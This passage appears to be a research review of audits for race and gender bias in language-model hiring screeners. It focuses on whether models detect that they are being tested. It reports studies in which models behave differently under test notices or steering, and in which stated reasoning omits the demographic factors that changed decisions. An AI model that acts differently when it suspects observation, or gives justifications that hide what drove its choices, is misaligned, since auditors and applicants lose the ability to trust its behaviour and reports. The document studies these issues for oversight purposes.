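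### Ruling out an effect of a given size

A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test distinguishes between these possibilities. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect worth excluding, and checks whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. To pass the test, the whole 90 percent confidence interval has to lie inside the margin.

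For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the penalty Lukk had found for Asian claimants. Their original 150 disguised hiring bundles were not enough. The estimate for Black names was +0.03 positions, where a positive figure favours Black names, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.15 to +0.20. They then added 600 more bundles. With all 750, the estimate was +0.008 positions and the 95 percent interval ran from −0.044 to +0.060. The standard error was 0.027, so the 90 percent interval is approximately

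0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or from −0.036 to +0.052

which lies inside the margin. The data therefore exclude a penalty for Black names as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants. The researchers ordered the extra bundles after seeing the first result, which they disclose, but they had set the margin before running them.

However, this compares different groups. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so there was no published penalty to look for among Black names. The +0.008 figure covers only Black names, and the original estimates for Asian names are too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions. The extra bundles also contained Asian names, so they could provide a more precise estimate.

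The equivalence test for ratings does not rule out an advantage for Black names in hiring almost as large as the one in aid. The margin was 0.090 points, and the data exclude only advantages above 0.084.

A planted control is another way to check whether an audit could have found an effect: the researcher inserts a disparity of known size and sees whether the analysis detects it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) notes that résumé audits rarely confirm that they can detect bias. Its own control confirmed that three models responded to real differences in candidate quality, but this does not show that the audit would have detected a small racial penalty. The audit found very little race or gender bias, even with weaker candidates, a more relaxed prompt and language about cultural fit.

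Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in the disguised triage rankings. Their estimates were 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations and 0.19 for one of 0.25. A standard deviation here is slightly more than one ranking position. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, close to the right size but indistinguishable from zero. The aid penalty would be about 0.06 on this scale, so the planted disparities do not show that the original sample could detect it. For hiring, the case against such a penalty depends on the extra bundles.

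Planting a disparity in the rankings also has a limit, because it tests only the statistical analysis. It cannot show that the models inferred what the names were meant to signal, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure this. If a model made little use of the names, the audit would find no gap however well the analysis worked.

The researchers added no extra ranking bundles for lending and triage. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, which are 2 and 3.5 times the aid penalty. They could therefore have missed a penalty as large as the aid penalty in either field.

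### Why did the aid result not carry over?

Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals on their own five models to test whether the newer models explained the difference. Compared with White claimants, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower and Black claimants were rated 0.193 points higher. Both differences are in the same direction as Lukk's, and the ranking penalty is almost the same size. Neither is statistically significant, so the rerun is only weak evidence that something about the aid appeals produces the pattern. The cause might be the subject, since people may judge need differently from qualifications, or the way Lukk constructed the texts.

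The studies also differed in whether models could declare a tie. Lukk's ranking prompt did not allow ties, although some models gave identical appeals the same rank anyway. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that part of Lukk's result may come from forcing an order, which also exaggerated small preferences in Chen and Xiao's experiment. But forcing an order on identical appeals cannot explain all of it, because the aid penalty also appeared in the disguised bundles, where the appeals differed and models almost never tried to tie. When Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data, it was 0.075 positions in the disguised bundles and 0.050 in the transparent ones. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the rankings give little support to the idea that disguise enlarges a gap.

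Candidate order had at least as clear an effect as names in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit. Being listed first in a disguised bundle moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. In standard deviations, the effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The paper's title refers to this comparison, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so it is safer to call them comparable. The rotation keeps list position from biasing the racial comparison, but an employer that submits candidates in order of arrival would not have this protection.

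### What a tie reveals

The equal splits in Lukk look like concealment. Models that gave different amounts to different groups in disguised bundles split the money equally when the comparison was obvious. Lukk argues that this behaviour was specific to race and gender, because when otherwise identical appeals gave different causes for the need, the median model split the money equally in only 3 percent of bundles. But many people would consider the cause a legitimate reason to give more or less, so a better control would vary a detail that should not matter.

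In Vohra and Ravikiran's race-only bundles, the models always ranked the applications equally, but they did the same in every detail-only bundle, where applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. The ties are therefore not evidence that models treat race as a special case. The instructions allowed equal ranks "if applications warrant equal priority", and applications that differ only in a hobby presumably do.

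Recognising a test may still have influenced the models, because they also described 89 percent of the detail-only bundles as fairness or bias tests. When the applications were identical, the models recognised a test and also had a good reason to declare a tie. To separate these two influences, an auditor would need either equally good applications in different words that models still recognise as a test, or identical applications that models take for routine work.

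Castleman and colleagues reworded one résumé in each equally qualified pair before adding demographic signals, and the models they tested often chose one candidate instead of declaring a tie. Identical wording may therefore explain many of the ties in other audits. However, Castleman and colleagues tested older models and did not design their experiment to measure whether models recognize an audit.

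The models tied every race-only bundle, so these bundles provide no estimate of a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran could not calculate, as Lukk did for aid, how much the disguise enlarged a gap in hiring. Any evidence of a preference has to come from the disguised bundles. If the models had been suppressing a preference against Black names in obvious comparisons, it should have appeared in the disguised bundles, unless the models recognised those too.

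If the 2 percent recognition rate is about right, the absence of a penalty is good evidence that these models were not hiding a penalty of the size Lukk reported. If 70 percent is closer, most of the rankings may show how the models behave when they suspect a test. In that case, the most informative models would be Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5, which were the least likely to call a disguised bundle a fairness test. Neither ranked Black names significantly lower in hiring, but their intervals extend to penalties of at least 0.20 standard deviations, several times the size of the aid penalty.

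### Twelve profiles and a very short prompt

The audit used only twelve profiles per field, all invented, so they may not represent real applicants. Leaving out any one profile or name changed the main estimates by no more than 0.02, so no single profile or name explains the result. The audit signaled race only through names, so it would miss any response to schools, languages or writing style.

The disguise may have made a preference harder to find. Profiles in *AgentFairBench* range from obviously strong to obviously weak. In hiring, a Claude Haiku model accepted 99.3 percent of the candidates meant to be clear acceptances, 50.7 percent of the borderline ones and 0.2 percent of the clear rejections. When candidates differ that much in strength, a slight preference for one name is unlikely to change their order. The effect of list position shows that some of Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings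 could still shift, but a bundle of four closely matched candidates would be a stricter test.

The prompts were also probably much shorter than a working screener's. They told the model that an application was under review, asked for a rating, decision or ranking, and allowed only numbers in reply. They did not describe an employer, and other researchers have found gaps that appear only when a prompt includes such details.

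Four of the five models answered without reasoning first. In a small test, the researchers turned reasoning on for two of them. The advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009, while the share of requests the models identified as fairness tests barely changed, from 64 to 62 percent.

The disguise also changes the task, because the model has a basis for ranking four different applications that it lacks when they are identical. So even a large difference in results between transparent and disguised bundles would not show that suspicion caused it.

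## Experiments that signal to a model that it is being tested

Researchers can check whether signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and varying how strong those signs are. They have done this with pronouns, numerical estimates, harmful requests and decisions about war, and the models' behaviour usually changed. None of these experiments concerns hiring, and no published hiring audit appears to include an explicit audit notice in only some of its prompts.

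Vohra and Ravikiran came closest to signalling a test by making some hiring comparisons more obvious than others, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models gave ties because they recognised a test.

### Prompts that look like a bias test

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied whether prompts included a task instruction and whether they mentioned gender, two common features of bias tests. They gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". In one task, the version with neither feature was an unfinished sentence about the word that comes to mind on hearing the attribute. Adding an instruction turned it into a question, and mentioning gender replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". Two of the four tasks, including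 multiple choice, made no sense without an instruction, so for those they varied only the mention of gender.

They measured the difference between two versions of a prompt as

distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

Suppose the shares of "he", "she" and "they" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one version and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3), or 0.3, because 0.3 of the probability has moved from "he" to "they". A distance of 0 means the shares are the same in both versions, and 1 is the maximum.

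For most of the models, the average distance was about 0.5, which means that about half of the probability moved between pronouns. That is a lot for a change in wording. Gao and Kreiss interpret it as a different choice of pronoun in roughly half of the cases, but the most likely pronoun can stay the same at this distance. For example, if the probability of "he" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other two pronouns each rise from 0.05 to 0.3, the distance is 0.5 and "he" is still the most likely.

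Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, though Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. In the more test-like prompts, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the change in "she" varied between models. This shift would be expected if models give fairer-looking answers in bias tests. However, asking for a gendered pronoun is a slightly different task from asking for a word, so some of the shift may have nothing to do with tests.

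Gao and Kreiss do not attribute the shift to evaluation awareness. A model may have learned from its training text that neutral pronouns are common in passages resembling bias tests, and could reproduce that pattern without inferring that it is being tested. In either case, its answers to test-like prompts would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. When the researchers reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, the scores changed and sometimes reversed.

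Most name-swap audits contain an instruction but don't mention race or gender. The instruction is a poor clue that a prompt is an audit, because prompts used for real screening also contain instructions. A mention of race or gender is a stronger clue.

### Announcing an evaluation

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models that they were being tested. They asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet with a friend depended on the answer. An estimate above a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would lead to a donation to a bad one. In half of the prompts, the causes were swapped.

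The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt did not mention a bet. A model that ignored the bet would therefore land on the good side about half the time, and the researchers defined

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

If 90 percent of estimates are on the good side, the bias is 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude Opus models scored about 0.8, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

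Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on some of the models with an added opening sentence that described the prompt as part of a model evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The bias fell in almost every model, often by a lot. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose estimates were now on the bad side more often than the good. An audit notice in a hiring prompt could similarly reverse a gap instead of removing it, as Weichselbaumer suspected had happened with employers in Berlin.

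The extra sentence did not mention bias or donations, but the bet was so odd that a model alerted to a test could easily infer the test's subject. An application from Lakisha Washington contains far fewer clues, so a similar notice might affect hiring decisions less.

### Could the models have suspected a test already?

Betley and colleagues used the notice to address the objection that the models showed bias because they had already recognised the scenario as artificial. They argue that this is unlikely, because a notice should have no effect on a model that already knows it is being tested.

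That argument works only if the models were already sure they were being tested. If a model suspected a test in only some runs, the notice could still change its behavior in the others. The direction of the change is better evidence. If suspicion had been causing the bias, more suspicion should have increased it, but the notice reduced it. Partial suspicion therefore doesn't explain the bias, unless the notice also affected the models in some other way.

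Partial suspicion could, however, have hidden some of the bias. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model already suspects a test. Then

measured bias = (1 − *s*) × bias without suspicion + *s* × bias with suspicion

Suppose the measured bias is 0.8 and suspicion reduces it to zero. If the model suspects a test in a tenth of its runs, its bias in the other runs must be 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. It can't suspect a test in more than a fifth of its runs, because its bias in the rest would then have to exceed 1, the maximum. So if ordinary suspicion has the same effect as the notice, a measured bias this large means hidden suspicion can't be common.

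The small gaps measured in hiring audits do not rule out a much larger gap in runs where the model does not suspect a test. As in the earlier invented example, the measured gap could be 0.3 points when the gap in those runs is 3 points.

There is some evidence that models often partly suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models that they were deployed, then asked whether they were in an evaluation or a real interaction. The models still answered "evaluation" 15 to 55 percent of the time. They gave that answer 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the text was written in the style of an AI researcher than when it was ordinary writing. These rates are probably too high for normal use, because the question itself may have suggested a test. Still, an experimenter who tells a model that a hiring prompt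 is real can't assume that it has stopped suspecting a test. If it hasn't, comparing a "test" notice with a "real" one would underestimate the effect of suspicion, because the model would be somewhat suspicious in both cases.

### Notices that name the purpose

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tried to separate the effect of testing from that of ordinary monitoring. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Some prompts began with one of four notices, and others had none. The table shows how many percentage points each notice added to the models' refusal rate.

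| Notice | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation (as a machine-style tag) | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation (as a sentence) | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit sentence increased refusals of harmful requests in every combination of model and language. The two logging notices are more informative for an auditor. Both said that the model's answers were being kept, but refusals rose 4.6 points more when the notice said a safety team would review them. Monitoring alone therefore explains only part of the effect. However, that notice also reminded the models that there were policies to follow, and this reminder might have had the same effect without any mention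 of a review.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that telling a model it is being tested can also change which facts it relies on. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell.

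Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight given to civilian deaths. In hiring, a notice might similarly change how much a degree or a break in employment counts, even if the callback gap stays the same.

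A notice could also shrink the callback gap without making a model fairer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average willingness to start a war fell from 26.83 to 0.06, which left almost no room for any of the five facts to affect its answers. If a screening model responded to an audit notice by approving nearly everyone, its callback gap would be close to zero. An auditor would need to compare approval rates as well as gaps to detect this.

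Garg and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which verbalised awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on behaviour. This may not conflict with the stronger effects found in experiments that used notices. A model that writes that a prompt might be a test is probably less certain than one told so outright, so experiments with explicit notices may overstate the effect of ordinary suspicion.

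### Changing awareness inside the model

Some researchers change a model's internal representation of being tested without changing the prompt. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified internal patterns that accompanied reasoning about tests in three open models, then edited the models to strengthen or weaken those patterns. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful requests involving real institutions, such as forging a transcript from a named university.

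| Model | Unedited | Awareness strengthened | Awareness weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Strengthening the models' awareness of being tested made QwQ and Distill-Qwen considerably more willing to carry out harmful requests, whereas the notices in Garg and colleagues' experiment made models more likely to refuse. One explanation is that a model that believes a request is only a test may conclude that complying would do no harm. Another is that it may try to please the examiner. If a hiring model concluded that its answers in an audit would do no harm, it might take less care than with a real application, and the audit would exaggerate its bias.

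Qwen3, by contrast, complied with harmful prompts about twice as often when the researchers weakened its awareness of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that this awareness had made the unedited model behave less harmfully. But strengthening the awareness also raised compliance slightly, so the editing itself may have weakened Qwen3's refusals. Testing an edit of the same size in a random direction would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful prompts. Another model judged those answers, however, and they doubt that it could reliably detect partial refusals.

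Heidari and colleagues also changed activations, using the direction they had derived from Hua and colleagues' pairs of "real user" and "AI evaluator" prompts. Pushing activations towards the evaluator side made models mention being tested more often, raising the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the score, because the models already rarely mentioned tests. Strong pushes damaged some models' output, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. The scores don't show whether a decision such as rejecting an applicant would change, because they measure only what the models wrote about tests.

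AI companies, including Anthropic, have run similar experiments on their own models. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness increased its misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). The effect was in the same direction as in Qwen3, but helping someone do harm is very different from favouring one applicant over another.

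### Is a notice information or an instruction?

Telling a model "this is a test of your behaviour" signals that it is being observed, but also implies that it should behave well. The model might respond only to that implication, as it would to an instruction to be careful. In that case, the effect would not show that the model behaves differently in unannounced audits.

Betley and colleagues provide some evidence that announcing an evaluation can reduce bias more than a simple instruction does. In a separate test, they added "Don't give a biased answer" to the estimation prompts. This reduced the bias of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7, whose bias almost vanished when they announced an evaluation in the prompt. The instruction was probably weak, though, because they had already asked for the most accurate estimate in the original prompt. Two longer system prompts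 that didn't announce an evaluation reduced the bias of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. One was the prompt that Anthropic publishes for its chat product, and the other emphasised transparency and opposition to deception.

The same researchers also compared runs where a model mentioned a test unprompted with runs where it did not. For the few models with enough such runs, bias was somewhat lower when the model mentioned a test. These prompts had no added notice that the model could have treated as an instruction. But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so whatever made a model think of tests in some runs may also have made it more careful.

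Changing a model's activations does not fully solve the problem either. Abdelnabi and Salem point out that reasoning about tests overlaps with reasoning about other things, such as whether a request violates safety guidelines. An edit that strengthens awareness of tests may therefore also make the model more cautious.

### A design that could separate them in hiring

An experiment could separate the two by using the same pairs of applications under five conditions. In four of them, the prompt contains a test notice, an instruction to avoid discrimination, both or neither. In the fifth, the prompt announces an unrelated test, such as whether the software can read the model's reply. The table gives invented callback gaps, in points favouring White names, to show the results expected under three explanations.

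| Text added to the prompt | The notice is only a reminder to be fair | The model reacts to any test | The model reacts only to fairness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Avoid discrimination" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "This is a test" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both statements | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "This is a test of the reply format" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The first three rows are the same under every explanation, so an experiment that only compared a notice with an instruction could not show which explanation is right. If the notice is merely a reminder, it should add little when the prompt already contains the instruction. If the model reacts to any test, even a notice about the reply format should reduce the gap. If the model reacts only to fairness tests, the notice about the format should have no effect, but the general notice should still add to the instruction's effect,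 provided that the model infers that the test is about fairness.

Two reminders may work better than one, so a smaller gap with both statements would not prove that the model responds to being observed. The researchers could check this by replacing the test notice with a second reminder of similar length and force. They should also use several wordings of each statement, in case one wording has its own effect, and ask the model in a separate session what each request was for, to see whether the notice leads it to identify the request as a test.

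The bigger difficulty is that most recent models have small gaps to begin with. If the instruction alone brings the gap to zero, the notice has nothing left to reduce. Small changes are also hard to measure. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring audit, GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 7.4 percent of 24,024 pairs. With that many pairs in each condition, and treating the conditions as independent, the margin of error for a change in the gap would be about

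1.96 × 100 × √(2 × 0.074 / 24,024) = 0.49 points

This error is small enough that the experiment could detect the fall from 3 points to 1 in the table, but it is larger than the gap for six of the fourteen models in that audit. Using the same applications in every condition might reduce the error somewhat.

Counting discordant pairs would help show whether a notice made GPT-5.4-mini disregard names, even though its gap was already close to zero. If it did, the share of discordant pairs should fall well below 7.4 percent. The experimenter would also have to check that the approval rate had stayed about the same, since a model that approves everyone has no discordant pairs.

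The same notices could also solve the problem Vohra and Ravikiran encountered. Adding a notice to their disguised bundles would make the models aware that they were being tested and still leave them a legitimate basis for ranking the candidates. If the ranking of Black and White names then changed, the change could not be due to identical applications.

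## What happens when realistic employer details are added

Researchers can also make an audit look more like ordinary screening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added an employer's name, location and company culture to a short hiring prompt. Callback gaps between otherwise identical candidates rose from almost nothing to as much as 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They did not measure whether the models took either prompt for a test, so the rise has several possible explanations.

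### From a short prompt to Meta's careers page

Karvonen and Marks tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B). They used 120 real résumés from information technology, but left out nine very long ones in most runs. They presented each résumé under the names and pronouns of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man, with one application per prompt.

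The simple prompt told the model to act as a candidate screening agent and answer yes or no. In the realistic version, the prompt said that Meta, General Motors or Palantir was hiring for mid-level technology roles and included several hundred words from the company's public careers page. Some versions added a selectivity rule. It said that more than 200 people had applied, that the company could interview only 10, and that the model should accept roughly the top 10 percent. (Ten out of 200 is 5 percent, so the rule was not quite consistent.)

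Every prompt, simple or realistic, also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was the forceful warning that had worked for Tamkin and colleagues, which rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them. The third was an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a three-paragraph statement of fairness principles. The researchers averaged the results across the four instructions.

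With the simple prompt, the average race gap was no more than 2 points for any of the seven models tested this way. With Meta's details added, the average gap ranged from 2.1 points for Gemma-2 27B to 11.6 for Mistral, always favouring Black candidates. The largest gap for a single instruction was 14.9 points. Gender gaps generally favoured women but were smaller.

None of the instructions worked reliably. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points with Tamkin and colleagues' warning, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other three instructions, but Gemini's gap was 10.8 points with the same warning. Forceful wording therefore does not explain why instructions worked so well in the earliest audit. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure in a Japanese corporate setting. All five models favoured women, and telling them to disregard gender did not reduce the preference in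 any of them, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of it.

Details about an employer do not always produce gaps this large. The gaps in the audits by Gao, Jiang and Yan and by An and colleagues were mostly small, even with real job postings. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their scenarios typically lacked a detailed job description. The scenarios included a lot about Meta's values but very little about what the job required, which may have let a name influence the decision more.

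### Colleges and diversity language

An employer can hide names from a model, so Karvonen and Marks also tested college affiliation as a cue to race. They anonymised the résumés and added a line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. With Meta's details in the prompt, all four open-weight models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by an average of 2.4 to 7.6 points.

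Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, and Morehouse is a men's college. The researchers' best evidence that race caused the gap is a later experiment in which they altered the models' internal representation of race and the gap mostly disappeared. Gaebler and colleagues would have missed this effect because they replaced every applicant's college with a large Texas university. The college and the name influenced decisions in the same direction here, but other cues may not.

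The careers page itself might have encouraged models to favour minorities, since Meta's page ends with a section on accessibility and on bringing together people from varied backgrounds. When Karvonen and Marks deleted that section and retested three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size. This is fairly good evidence that explicit diversity language did not cause the gaps, but it is not conclusive, because the remaining text still included "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone", and the anti-bias instructions still mentioned race and gender. Their Palantir prompt, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates, but that prompt also included a request for a wide range of backgrounds.

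### Reasoning that never mentions race

Karvonen and Marks then asked models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. With Meta's details but no selectivity rule, Gemini's race gap fell from 8.4 points to almost zero. GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by an average of 3.9 points, down from 6.6, although the researchers describe the gap as eliminated for all the commercial models. The Claude comparison is harder to interpret because they used Claude Sonnet 4 for the direct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the answers with reasoning.

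With the selectivity rule added, the gaps in favour of Black candidates were 7.4 points for Gemini, 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Reasoning therefore did not protect against bias in general. Tan and colleagues also scored their résumés with and without a request for a rationale, and the request did not reliably reduce bias.

An employer might not catch the problem by reading the models' reasoning. In conditions where the models had shown a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which race or gender appeared as part of a model's justification.

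A closer test of Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason before it answers, used a looser selectivity rule of 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants because the model rejected almost everyone under the usual rule. With this change, 39 percent of candidates passed. Claude selected Black candidates and women for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than White candidates and men. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when only the demographic signal changed. Claude did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning in any of those cases.

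In one of these cases, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same résumé. For both, it listed long experience, an engineering degree and leadership as strengths, and a military background and a poorly formatted résumé as weaknesses. It concluded that Williams's skills were transferable and the format a minor issue, but that the same weaknesses might put Baker outside the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

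The 63 résumés are more than half of those in the experiment, so some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Nghiem and colleagues found such variation to be common in résumé summaries, but it would not explain why the decisions favoured Black and female candidates overall. The omission doesn't prove that Claude was hiding anything. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening a résumé doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, so a model can reach a decision first and then produce a plausible justification. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs of race- and gender-related activity in the later layers of models whose written reasoning mentioned neither, but drew no firm conclusion from it.

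If a model's reasoning can leave out a factor that changes interview rates by 10 points, it can presumably also leave out a suspicion that the application is a test.

### An automated search for unmentioned influences

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasoning. They had a language model read 30 applications and propose features that might affect a decision. They then created two versions of each application, one emphasising the feature and one removing or reversing it, and applied McNemar's test to the discordant pairs, where the decision differed between versions. A feature counted as unmentioned even if the model being tested cited it as a reason in up to 30 percent of those pairs.

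The researchers used 1,336 inputs from Karvonen and Marks's résumé collection and a single software engineering job description. They tested Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Five of the seven favoured women, usually without saying so, and five favoured Black-sounding names. The effects were about 3 to 5 points. QwQ also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description did not ask for any language.

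Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to reasoning, since all their models reasoned before answering. The drop for Gemini fits this explanation, but they also used a different job description and some different models. They call their figures lower bounds because their strict statistical rules discard borderline effects. Those rules probably did cause them to miss some biases, but they also removed small estimates and kept larger ones, so the reported effects could just as easily be too large.

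In a control test, Gemma-3 27B was instructed to favour or disfavour particular features, either secretly or while openly stating the preference. The method detected 85 percent of the secret preferences and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones.

Grok's reasoning mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models' reasoning did. On unaltered applications, it cited one race-related feature 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. For example, it described a candidate named Shanice as probably belonging to an underrepresented minority. Such remarks don't show that race affected the decision. In loan applications, Grok's reasoning sometimes mentioned a demographic factor and then dismissed it as irrelevant. An auditor who relied on stated reasoning might therefore wrongly suspect Grok and clear a model with a larger gap between demographic groups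 because its reasoning didn't mention them.

### Neutralising race inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the four open-weight models from using race and gender at all. They gave each model short decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, compared its activations for the two groups, and derived a direction *u*, scaled to length 1, that separated them. They then changed every set of activations *v* to

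*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the value of *v* · *u* is 3 for a White-named candidate and 1 for a Black-named one, *b* is 2, and the edit gives both candidates a value of 2. The other information in the activations stays the same.

Averaged over the four instructions, the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting and usually to under 1. It also worked in the college test, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

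The edit apparently also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient. With Meta's details and the legal reminder, the model passed 43 percent of White candidates and 56 percent of Black candidates before the edit, and 72 and 73 percent after it. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but removing only the difference between the groups should have produced a rate between 43 and 56 percent.

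### A failed attempt to provoke bias

*Minimal But Conditional*, the July 2026 audit of three models, found very little race or gender bias. It used weaker candidates, a more relaxed prompt and the culture-fit language employers use to try to provoke bias. Only the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

The audit's positive control confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. Without it, equal ratings for Black and White candidates might only mean that the models gave everyone similar ratings whatever the résumé contained.

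The models consistently preferred candidates who appeared more experienced. Most of this preference was an artefact of how the résumés had been constructed, though it could have been mistaken for age discrimination. For example, if an auditor suggests that a candidate is older by giving them an earlier graduation date and two more jobs, a model that rewards experience will seem to prefer older people. After closer inspection, only a modest effect remained, and it appeared when the prompt was casual.

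This result does not necessarily contradict Karvonen and Marks. The prompts used general language about cultural fit instead of a real company's name and careers page, and the models were about a year newer. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised audit also tested 2026 models and found no statistically significant preference in hiring. Developers may have reduced the gaps in the meantime, but nobody appears to have tested this by rerunning the Meta prompts on current models.

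### How much did the pass threshold matter?

Employer details could widen the gap in pass rates between groups even if the model favours one group no more strongly than before. If the details make the model stricter, more candidates fall near the pass mark, where a small advantage can change the decision.

Suppose that a model's private assessments of candidates follow a bell curve and that one group has an advantage of *d* standard deviations. For a small advantage, the callback gap is approximately

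gap = 100 × *d* × (height of the bell curve at the pass mark)

The curve's height at the pass mark is 0.399 when half of candidates pass, 0.175 when 10 percent pass and 0.048 when 98 percent pass. An advantage of 0.1 standard deviations therefore produces gaps of 4.0, 1.8 and 0.5 points, respectively. Because of this, the same preference could look like a serious problem in one audit and be undetectable in another with a different pass rate.

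The wording of a prompt can change how strict a model is. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of college admissions, reports that a Gemma model admitted 74.2 percent of applicants in one tier of colleges when the prompt omitted the college's acceptance rate, and 33.3 percent when the prompt stated it. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, all seven models became stricter when the prompt included details about Meta, even without the selectivity rule.

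The table uses their published pass rates, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates and negative ones favour White candidates. The last column shows the gap that the formula above gives at the Meta prompt's pass rate if the advantage implied by the simple prompt stays the same.

| Model | Pass rate, simple | Gap, simple | Pass rate, Meta | Gap, Meta | Gap expected from the pass rate alone |
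|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 | 1.4 |
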